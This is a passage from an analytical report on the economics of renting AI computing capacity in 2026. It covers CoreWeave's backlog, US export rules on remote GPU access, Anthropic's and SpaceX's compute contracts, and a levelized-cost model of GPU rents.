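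The calculation assumes that on-demand GPUs will be available when the company wants them, but in a shortage they may not be, and their price can rise sharply. CoreWeave's managers reported raising prices by about 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. A customer with a fixed long-term price would have avoided both increases, so inference companies without long-term contracts in 2026 probably paid much more.

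Short contracts are attractive to cloud companies while prices are rising. CoreWeave's managers partly attributed the improvement in its third-quarter profit margin to them, but did not disclose how much revenue they supply. The company has also arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts, so at least some lenders will now accept them. If supply catches up with demand, these contracts will expire first, and CoreWeave will have to replace them at lower prices.

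### What backlog measures

Cloud companies publish the total value of their signed contracts as backlog, which investors often treat as a forecast of revenue. CoreWeave's backlog was $55.6 billion at the end of September 2025. It was about $104 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*, and about $132.5 billion at the end of that September.

CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion of revenue in that last quarter, presumably nearly all of it under existing contracts, which reduced its backlog. It must therefore have added about $32 billion of new commitments to reach the September figure, including more than $25 billion signed early in the quarter. Expected prepayments for capacity still to come are somewhat under $6 billion. If they relate mainly to these new contracts, customers are paying up to 19% in advance. That is within the range CoreWeave gave in 2025, although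 the two sets of contracts may not match exactly.

CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2025 define backlog as remaining performance obligations plus other amounts that the company estimates it will earn under committed contracts. Remaining performance obligations are the standard accounting measure of what a company has contracted to supply but not yet delivered, so backlog is the broader figure. Both parts are "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", which means CoreWeave has to supply working machines before it can collect payment.

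Much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet. CoreWeave expected to be running more than 1,850 megawatts by the end of 2026, about 40% of the 4,600 megawatts it has under contract. It did not raise that target when it raised its revenue and profit forecasts.

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $14.6 billion a year, so the backlog equals nine years of revenue at that rate. It is this large because many of the contracts are for machines that CoreWeave hasn't switched on, not because customers have signed nine-year contracts. Even if every GPU now running had five years left on its contract, those GPUs would bring in about $73 billion at the current rate. The remaining $60 billion, nearly half the backlog, would have to come from new capacity. New capacity's actual share is probably larger, since many existing contracts are already partly used up.

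If CoreWeave ran all 4,600 megawatts and earned $9 million a year from each, as it did in the third quarter, its revenue would be about $41 billion a year and it would work through its $132.5 billion backlog in a little over three years. It won't have all that power for some time, so most of the money is likely to arrive from 2028 onwards. This revenue is much less certain than the signed contracts might suggest, because it depends on landlords, grid operators and equipment suppliers that CoreWeave doesn't control.

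Backlog measures revenue, not profit. Once CoreWeave has agreed a price, it bears any increase in chip, interest or construction costs unless the contract lets it pass the increase on. A growing backlog can therefore include contracts that will lose money.

### How many customers owe the money

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and about 67% in 2025. But the largest customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell from 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than 35% by the autumn, Alpha Spread reports. The two shares can move in opposite directions because revenue comes from contracts signed in earlier years, while backlog also includes contracts for machines that CoreWeave has yet to deliver. Microsoft's share of revenue should fall as those machines start up.

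A customer with 35% of the September 2025 backlog would still have owed CoreWeave about $19 billion, more than the company now earns in a year. Investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default, made up more than 60% of the total. Customers with weaker credit or no rating owed the rest, up to $22 billion. The backlog has since more than doubled to $132.5 billion, so both percentages may be out of date.

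Having more customers makes a provider less dependent on any one of them, but several AI developers could get into difficulty together if investors stopped funding them or if businesses bought less AI than expected. A hyperscaler that rents GPUs for its cloud customers is more likely to pay, because it has other income and would owe the rent even if those customers left. However, it may not renew once it has built enough capacity of its own.

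### Whom a cloud company may serve

US law also limits which customers a cloud company can accept. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China from 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export. This history comes from the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

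The position changed on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the bureau collects comments. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers access to "a significant volume of computing power". The licence requirement applies to the chips, although some news summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), have incorrectly described the rule as treating remote access as an export.

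Those customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. Indirect access also counts, so a cloud company can't avoid the rule by renting to an intermediary that it knows will rent to a Chinese developer. The bureau expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and it will judge licence applications case by case.

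Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. About 200 GB300s, or fewer than three full racks, are enough. Nscale's planned cluster in Ward County would have about 500 times as many GB300s. The rule therefore affects ordinary commercial clusters as well as the largest ones, but a customer renting a few servers remains well below the threshold.

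A company can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

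The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre abroad bought GPUs for a European customer and later rents them to a Chinese one above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. The rule therefore leaves a cloud company with fewer possible customers for its GPUs when a contract ends. During a contract, a customer might sublet its capacity or be bought by a Chinese company, so cloud companies will probably ask customers to disclose changes of ownership and accept limits on subletting.

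Data centres that were already supplying significant computing to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two. Take-or-pay terms may offer little protection, because a customer's promise to pay is of limited use if the cloud company can't lawfully supply that customer. Who bears the loss will depend on how each contract deals with changes in the law.

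Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, are exempt. A Chinese internet company could therefore keep renting a large cluster abroad for recommendations, but its supplier would need a licence before the company trained a language model there.

The early commercial effect seems considerable. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by 5 December, equal to nearly a tenth of CoreWeave's backlog. Some of the delayed contracts may resume once suppliers obtain licences. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad, possibly because inference is easier than training to divide among small, separate sites. But the rule makes no general exception for inference, and a service that balances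 its traffic across several sites could make them "linked".

The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. CoreWeave, which has contracted for power in Indonesia, should qualify. A European neocloud such as Nebius or Nscale would need a licence to install the same GPUs there, which gives American companies an advantage in signing customers who want capacity in Southeast Asia. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the threshold and the treatment of linked sites.

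## Why AI developers rent, own and sublet computing capacity

A developer that signs a five-year take-or-pay contract takes on much of the financial burden of owning GPUs, but the cloud company keeps the machines at the end. Economists call the choice between owning and renting a make-or-buy decision. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that a firm will do a job itself when organising the work internally costs less than using the market, counting the cost of finding suppliers and negotiating with them as well as the price. These other costs are large for an AI developer, and some favour renting while others favour owning.

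### Money, time and skill

Developers rent partly because they cannot pay for everything at once. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. By the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies have to raise the money to build what those leases cover.

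Anthropic still needs financing to pay its rent, and Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to it, has agreed to provide up to $42 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest rate is 9% and that the interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At that rate, a dollar left outstanding for five years would grow to $1.54. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, paid an average of 7.9% on its debt in the third quarter, so it may be borrowing more cheaply than Anthropic, one of the largest developers. The comparison is rough because many of CoreWeave's lenders have a claim on its GPUs and customer contracts.

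Renting can also be much faster than building. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it was renting all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, and the first capacity was due the same month. A new site could have taken years to get a grid connection.

A company that owns a cluster can't always use it well. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, which rented the cluster, has spent years on software that assigns work to different chips in different clouds, so the cluster may have been more useful to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

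### Too much capacity or too little

Renting protects a developer from uncertain demand only if the contract is short. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June. The company's fixed or minimum purchase commitments were then $265.6 billion, about 25 times as much.

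Short contracts avoid this mismatch but cost more. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term capacity for a fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. But its revenue grew 47% that quarter, and without the extra capacity Anthropic would probably have had to turn customers away.

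A developer that has leased more computing capacity than it needs can try to sublet the excess. Brokers have described AI start-ups quietly doing this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Brokers hear about spare capacity before it affects company accounts, but they see only the deals that pass through them, so their reports are good evidence that subletting happens but weaker evidence of how common it is.

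If a developer has reserved 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each and no longer needs 3,000 of them, the idle GPUs cost it $65.7 million a year. Subletting them at $1.50 an hour would recover $39.4 million, so it makes sense even though the developer loses $1 per GPU-hour. The cloud company may dislike this because its customer is now competing with it for tenants, probably when demand is already weak.

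Subletting can also be profitable. If market rents have risen to $4 per GPU-hour, the same developer makes $1.50 on every hour it sublets. Rents rose sharply during 2026, so some developers with older contracts may have sublet for profit rather than because their business was shrinking.

### Why some developers want more control

Anthropic's main suppliers are also its competitors. The company warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from the capacity it buys. All three have invested in Anthropic and are also customers for its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A neocloud that doesn't train models has less reason to favour its own products, but it may depend more on lenders.

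A developer that owns its chips also avoids paying the cloud company's profit, but that profit is only part of the difference between the rent and the price of the chips. In Microsoft's contract with IREN, the rent exceeds the cost of the equipment by about $3.9 billion. IREN has to pay for the building, electricity, staff and interest out of that amount before it makes any profit, and a developer that owned the same machines would have most of those expenses too.

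Custom chips are another reason to own. A company that designs its own chip can fit it to its own models and avoid paying Nvidia's margin, but it can't rent that chip from a neocloud that only has Nvidia GPUs, so someone has to have the chips made to order. Google and Amazon do this for their own chips, which they use themselves and rent to others. Anthropic uses over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technologies over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It also runs models on Google's chips and on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

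OpenAI has been moving in the same direction. In October 2025, it and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. The Information has since reported talks about putting OpenAI's "Jalapeño" chips in a data centre belonging to the developer SB Energy. OpenAI could therefore design the chips while another company owned the building.

OpenAI has also spread its cloud purchases across providers. In October 2025 it announced that it would buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Within a week, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

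### Hold-up

A supplier and a customer may have many alternatives before they sign a contract but very few afterwards. If one of them has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, gives the classic account.

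Their example is a printing press. The owner charges a publisher $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the cost of the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can threaten to leave unless the owner accepts a little over $3,500, and the owner will do better by agreeing. The amount at risk is:

contract price − price the next-best customer would pay = $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

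An owner who foresees this may refuse to buy the press. One solution is for the publisher to own it, and another is a long contract that fixes the price before anyone invests. Paul Joskow tested the second solution in a 1987 study of nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and power companies. He found that they signed longer contracts when they had made investments specific to each other, such as a power plant next to one mine. His study is stronger evidence than the best-known case in the original paper, General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, because Coase and others later disputed the facts of that case.

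A customer that has prepaid 20% has less to gain from walking away, and the supplier has less of its own money at risk. But prepaying also leaves the customer vulnerable if the supplier demands more money before delivering. Staged deliveries and a right to cancel if delivery is late reduce that risk.

The length of Anthropic's commitments roughly fits the theory. It can leave its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and many other customers could use those GPUs. Its chip leases with Broadcom run for five years. Some power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years, with take-or-pay terms and uncapped fuel costs that pass to Anthropic. A gas plant built for one campus would be hard to use for anyone else, so its owner needs the longest commitment.

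Hold-up is probably only one of several reasons for the long contract terms. Contract length also depends partly on how long the asset lasts. A gas plant lasts for decades, but a 20-year contract for a particular GPU would make little sense. Lenders also want the customer's payments to last at least as long as the loan.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud services and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. These totals overlap and cover different dates, so adding them would count some commitments twice.

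| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases, 30 June 2026 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not started, 30 June 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| Minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, amended prospectus of 2 November | $276.2 billion |
| Commitments of every kind, same prospectus | $895.4 billion |
| Part of the $895.4 billion that is conditional or that a party can terminate | $213.8 billion |
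| Part of the $895.4 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |

Anthropic has committed $276.2 billion to three cloud companies on take-or-pay terms, so it must pay for the computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the companies deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Much of the $213.8 billion depends on suppliers securing financing or buildings. Nscale has to use its best efforts to obtain financing, and nearly all of the $35 billion commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure its facility lease. The neoclouds can use these contracts to seek loans, and Anthropic can exit them if lenders refuse.

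The $69.8 billion due within a year is the more useful figure for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion, which would not quite cover the commitments even before salaries and other expenses. Anthropic needs to keep growing or raising money, although it could grow much more slowly than it did in 2026.

Anthropic has also started arranging its own sites through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. It aims to secure buildings early and choose the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. The first of these sites opened in 2026, and Fluidstack, TeraWulf's tenant at Lake Mariner, is one of the companies developing and operating the sites.

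The data centres that press reports describe as Anthropic's own mostly belong to others. In August Anthropic set up Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC would own the platform, which will build sites and lease them to Anthropic on long terms. Anthropic gets a building designed for its needs without having to buy it, but gives up some flexibility because the landlord of a purpose-built site will want a long lease.

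### SpaceX as a landlord to its rivals

SpaceX trains its own models and also rents GPUs to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. It disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The final version in June covered about 325,000 GPUs. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), Google signed for about 110,000 on 5 June. Anthropic then expanded its agreements several times and gave new terms in its own prospectus in October.

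| Customer and date of disclosure | Monthly fee at full delivery | Total if it runs to the end | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | About August 2026 |
| Google, June 2026 | $920 million | about $30.4 billion | After 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | about $3.1 billion | up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027, for separate agreements |

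Once all the capacity is delivered, which is expected in December, the two customers would together pay about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. That is as much as the entire neocloud sector was collecting in mid-2026.

The June terms work out to about $5.30 per GPU-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google. Anthropic was probably renting a larger share of older chips, so the gap doesn't show that Google negotiated badly.

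The totals are much less certain than the monthly fees. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, both agreements would be over by about the end of June 2027, and it would have paid at most about $22 billion from December onwards, or 18% of the $120.5 billion. Google could leave at the end of March after paying about $5.5 billion at the full rate, also 18% of its total.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. The company told the US securities regulator that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that SpaceX cited this and the 90-day exit to explain why it didn't substantially depend on Anthropic. In the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion, came from a single customer, which Bloomberg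 later identified as Anthropic.

The first test of redeployment is a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia GPU. In a note to clients on 24 November, SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on the cluster and that SpaceX was looking for new tenants for early 2027. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from a Chinese technology news site, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both trace the news to this note, so neither independently confirms it.

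SpaceX is asking about $5 per GPU-hour for the H200s, 23% below the market price of $6.53. Renting them all out continuously at $5 would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, roughly $670 million less than at the market price. That suggests SpaceX can find another use for the chips but may have to offer a discount to rent out so many at once. It might not lose much compared with what Anthropic was paying, since $5 is close to the June average for a mix of older and newer chips.

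Anthropic faces its own hold-up risk. It normally arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, but from early 2027 SpaceX, a rival, could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity with three months' notice. SpaceX could threaten to do so unless Anthropic paid more, and Anthropic might have to accept when GPUs are scarce. The longer initial periods in the October terms delayed this risk, and Anthropic expects capacity from its other contracts to replace short-term capacity as it arrives. However, nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027, so much of that capacity may arrive too late to help.

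SpaceX may be in no position to make such a threat. It has already cut its asking prices for small clusters, and it is still buying heavily. Analysts at Nomura expect it to take 20% to 40% of Nvidia's NVL72 server racks in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026). The same article describes unconfirmed posts that Anthropic would not keep its SpaceX leases beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. He later said that Google wanted to rent more.

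### A separate business with overlapping owners

Renting out GPUs is a different business from developing models. A company that rents them out needs cheap finance, reliable buildings and a new tenant whenever a contract ends, while a developer needs researchers and customers for its models. SpaceX could not make full use of Colossus 1 for Grok, but it could still rent it out for more than a billion dollars a month.

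The companies are much harder to separate, because they trade with and invest in one another. SpaceX's AI division, which grew mainly by renting out capacity, brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, just over half of the group's revenue. Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Google also rents GPUs from SpaceX and reportedly held a stake of around 6% in the company before its listing, according to robonomics in *SpaceX*. If Anthropic moved work from SpaceX to Google, Google would sell more computing, but SpaceX, in which it has invested, would lose revenue.

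These overlaps make the supply of rented GPUs less predictable. A neocloud can do little with idle GPUs except rent them to another tenant, but SpaceX or Google can use them to train a model. Either company might therefore withdraw GPUs when it needs them for its own research, or suddenly offer a large amount of capacity when its plans change.

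## What a rented GPU costs and earns

The owner of a GPU pays most of its cost before anyone rents it, then tries to earn the money back through hourly fees. Electricity companies have the same problem with power stations, and their formula for levelized cost works for GPUs with few changes. *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation*, from the US energy laboratory NLR, describes this cost as the minimum price at which a project breaks even.

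### The required rent

For a GPU, the formula is:

required rent per hour = (K × c + O) ÷ (8,760 × u)

where c = i(1 + i)^n ÷ ((1 + i)^n − 1)

- K is the installed cost per GPU, including its share of the server and the network.
- i is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require.
- n is the number of years over which the owner recovers K.
- O is the yearly operating cost per GPU, including building rent and electricity.
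- u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for.

The factor c turns a single payment into equal yearly ones, as a fixed-rate mortgage does. Over five years it is 0.237 at 6% interest, 0.264 at 10% and 0.298 at 15%. At 10%, $1,000 of equipment therefore costs its owner $264 a year, compared with $200 without interest.

The variable u counts all hours sold, including those that a take-or-pay customer leaves idle. The formula assumes that the rent never changes and that the GPU is worth nothing after n years.

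### A GB300 in 2026

The best public evidence on equipment cost comes from purchase orders for racks of 72 GB300s. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), on the website of the venture-capital firm Wing, puts the rack at just under $5 million and the total cost, including getting it running in an existing data centre, at $5.68 million, or about $78,900 per GPU. The orders were small, and hyperscalers pay less.

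Data Gravity allows about $318,000 a year per rack for colocation, or $4,400 per GPU. This matches the rent on 135 kilowatts at CBRE's average asking price for the end of 2025. Landlords usually bill for electricity separately, so that cost must be added. A GB300 needs about 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. At 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US industrial price in June 2026, running one at full power for a year costs about $1,700. That brings O to $6,100, excluding storage and staff.

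Suppose the owner needs a 10% return, recovers its money over five years and sells 90% of the hours:

($78,900 × 0.2638 + $6,100) ÷ (8,760 × 0.9) = $3.41 per hour

The price of the machine plus interest makes up 77% of the total cost, building rent 16% and electricity 6%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay the same.

| Input changed | New value | Required rent per hour |
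|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, five years, 90% sold | $3.41 |
| Cost of capital | 6% | $3.15 |
| Cost of capital | 15% | $3.76 |
| Hours sold | 100% | $3.07 |
| Hours sold | 80% | $3.84 |
| Hours sold | 60% | $5.12 |
| Years of recovery | Three | $4.80 |
| Years of recovery | Four | $3.93 |
| Years of recovery | Six | $3.07 |

Interest affects the price less than the other two inputs do over these ranges. An owner that raises money at 6% instead of 10% can charge 26 cents less, but one that sells 60% of its hours instead of 90% has to charge $1.71 more. Doubling the price of electricity would add 22 cents.

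Epoch AI, a research group, modelled a one-gigawatt data centre owned by a hyperscaler and found that the recovery period had a similar effect. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A GPU's earnings depend on the contract. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) put the going rate for a six-year fixed contract in July at about $4.00 an hour. If every hour were sold for six years, the owner in this example would need $2.76 an hour to earn its 10% return. At $4.00, it would keep about $10,800 a year per GPU on top of that return, less whatever it spends on storage and staff.

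### Why published costs are often lower

Data Gravity's own cost estimate is $2.56 per hour, assuming 90% of the hours are sold. It spreads the purchase price over five years and adds colocation, but leaves out the cost of capital. Financing accounts for about 64 cents of the gap between this estimate and $3.41, and electricity accounts for most of the rest.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that a GB300 costs an operator that owns it $2.36 per hour. This estimate does include the cost of the data centre. A buyer could reach that figure by paying about $61,000 per GPU, roughly a fifth less than in the small orders, raising money at 6% and keeping the GPUs in use every hour. A hyperscaler could plausibly meet these conditions, but most neoclouds could not.

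Simpler formulas can make renting look like a bad deal by leaving out some of the costs of ownership. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds up depreciation, electricity and maintenance to get $0.79 an hour for an A800, an older Nvidia chip, and compares this with cloud prices of $2.82 to $5.64. The $0.79 excludes the host server, network, building, staff and cost of capital.

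### Residual value and falling rents

An owner that expects to sell its GPUs at the end, or to keep renting them out, can charge less in the meantime. If each GPU will then be worth S, the formula becomes:

required rent per hour = (K × c − S × (c − i) + O) ÷ (8,760 × u)

In the five-year example, the rent falls by about 16 cents for every 10% of the installed cost that the owner gets back at the end. A residual value of 15% lowers it from $3.41 to $3.17.

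Residual value matters more when the recovery period is short. Over three years, each 10% of installed cost that a GPU retains reduces the rate its owner needs by about 30 cents an hour. An owner that recovers its money in three years and then has a GPU worth half its installed cost needs $3.29 an hour, less than an owner that takes five years and ends with a worthless GPU. The recovery period alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an owner is being cautious. Analysts disagree widely about how long GPUs keep their value.

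Assuming a constant rent suits a five-year fixed contract much better than it suits an owner that finds new customers every year, because newer chips tend to push down the rent of older ones. If rents fell by 15% a year, the owner in the example would have to start at $4.47 to earn the same return, and would be charging $2.33 by the fifth year. Rents can also rise, as they did in 2026. In *Neocloud Unit Economics*, Philpot criticises models that fix the direction of rents in advance, and his own calculator lets the user choose it.

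### Why an unsold hour is lost for good

Unlike factory goods, an unsold GPU-hour can't be stored and sold later. Keeping the GPU in service for longer is a poor way to recover the lost income, since an old chip usually earns less and the building rent continues.

The owner also saves very little when a GPU is idle. In the example, a GB300 uses about 19 cents of electricity an hour at full power and still draws some power when idle. The loan and the lease cost the same either way. An owner with idle GPUs is therefore better off accepting almost any rent above 19 cents an hour than getting nothing. If many owners had idle GPUs at once, competition could push rents far below the $3.41 they need to recover their investment.

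*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much of the cost is fixed. Kingsley models one megawatt of computing, with 720 GPUs that run trained AI models for customers. In his model, recovering the capital makes up 87.3% of the total cost, electricity 3.7%, and labour, software and water the other 9%.

| Assumption | Value in Kingsley's model |
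|---|---|
| Servers | $3.9 million per rack of 72 GPUs |
| Building | $11,000 per kilowatt |
| Network and storage | $1,800 per kilowatt |
| Recovery period | Four years, with 15% residual value |
| Cost of capital | 11% |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |

Kingsley assumed the rack price instead of getting a quotation, and says it is the number that most needs replacing. The assumed price is about what SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 for a rack of GB200s, the previous model, including network and storage, but well below the prices in the GB300 orders. A higher price would raise the capital share.

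Two other choices in the model raise the capital share. It recovers the cost of the building in four years, though buildings last much longer. It also appears to charge 11% interest on the full purchase price every year, even as the owner recovers that money. With the formula above, the same inputs give a capital share of 86%. If the building's yearly cost is 13% of its price, the factor that Epoch AI uses for facilities, the share is about 85%. The model's figure of 87.3% is therefore roughly right, even if it is too precise.

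A neocloud that leases its building counts the rent as an operating cost, which is why capital recovery is only 77% of the total cost in the GB300 example. But the rent is as fixed as the loan payments, and together they make up 94% of the total.

### Who pays for the quiet hours

*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one public marketplace for running AI models had 2.6 times as much traffic in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest. A fleet just large enough for that peak would be in use 69% of the time on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin. At those usage rates, an hour of actual use in the GB300 example would cost $4.45 or $4.88, compared with $3.07 if the GPUs were always busy.

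Under a take-or-pay contract, the AI developer bears that extra cost. Philpot treats fleets built for such contracts as effectively 100% sold before the GPUs arrive. An owner that lists its machines on a marketplace bears the cost itself. Philpot estimates that such an owner needs to sell about 70% of its hours to break even. At 70%, the GB300 owner would need $4.39 an hour. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells hardware to bitcoin miners, and the 70% figure depends on his assumptions.

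Serving several customers helps, provided they are busy at different times. In Kingsley's model, the idle and reserve capacity that n customers need, compared with what each would need alone, shrinks by a factor of:

√((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

Here ρ is the correlation between customers' demand. For eight customers with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.62, so 15% idle time falls to about 9%. In the GB300 example, this would lower the required rent from $3.61 to $3.39. If all eight were busy at the same times, ρ would be 1 and pooling them would not reduce idle time. Customers in different time zones are therefore worth more to an owner than the same number in one city.

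Companies that run models for others also sell spare capacity in quiet hours at a discount to customers who can wait. They usually charge half the standard price for work completed within a day, however busy the machines are. In a simulation with 512 chips, Zhu found that adjusting the discounted price and the mix of models to match conditions raised profit by 7.4%, which is useful but not enough to make an oversized fleet profitable.

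### Testing the formula on IREN's contract with Microsoft

IREN's contract with Microsoft has enough public numbers to test the formula. MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives revenue of $1.94 billion a year and an expected margin of 85% before interest, tax and depreciation. That margin implies operating costs of about $290 million a year.

At a 6% cost of capital, IREN needs $1.38 billion a year to recover the $5.8 billion price of the equipment over five years. It owns the site, so it also has to recover the cost of the buildings. If they cost $10 million per megawatt of IT load, the top of TeraWulf's range for Lake Mariner, the buildings for the contract's 200 megawatts would cost $2 billion. Applying the same 13% yearly factor gives $260 million a year.

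| Per year, at 6% | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,940 million |
| Operating costs | −$290 million |
| Equipment | −$1,380 million |
| Buildings | −$260 million |
| Surplus | about $10 million |

On these assumptions, the contract barely breaks even, so any real profit has to come from two things the table omits. One is Microsoft's 20% prepayment, which IREN starts to credit against the bills after month 24, according to TechInformed. Having that money early is worth roughly $95 million a year to IREN if it spreads the credit evenly over the last three years. The other is the value of the GPUs in the early 2030s. If they are still worth 15% of what IREN paid, that adds about $150 million a year.

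At a 10% cost of capital, the small surplus would become a shortfall of about $140 million a year, which the prepayment would roughly cover. The Energy Mag reports that IREN actually borrowed $3.6 billion against this contract at 6%. The loan and the prepayments together paid for 96% of the GPUs.

IREN's newer contracts look far better. In August 2026 it reported three-year deals worth more than $20 million a year per megawatt, about twice what Microsoft pays. If equipment and buildings cost the same per megawatt as before, IREN would need about $14 million a year per megawatt to cover its other costs and recover the cost of the equipment within three years at 9%. It would also still own the GPUs when the contracts ended. Newer equipment may well cost more, so the surplus is probably smaller than these figures imply, but IREN estimates that these projects pay back their capital in about two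 years.

The customers are also providing more of the capital. The August contracts included prepayments of 45% to 55% of the GPUs' cost. By November, new customers were prepaying 90%, according to *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026).

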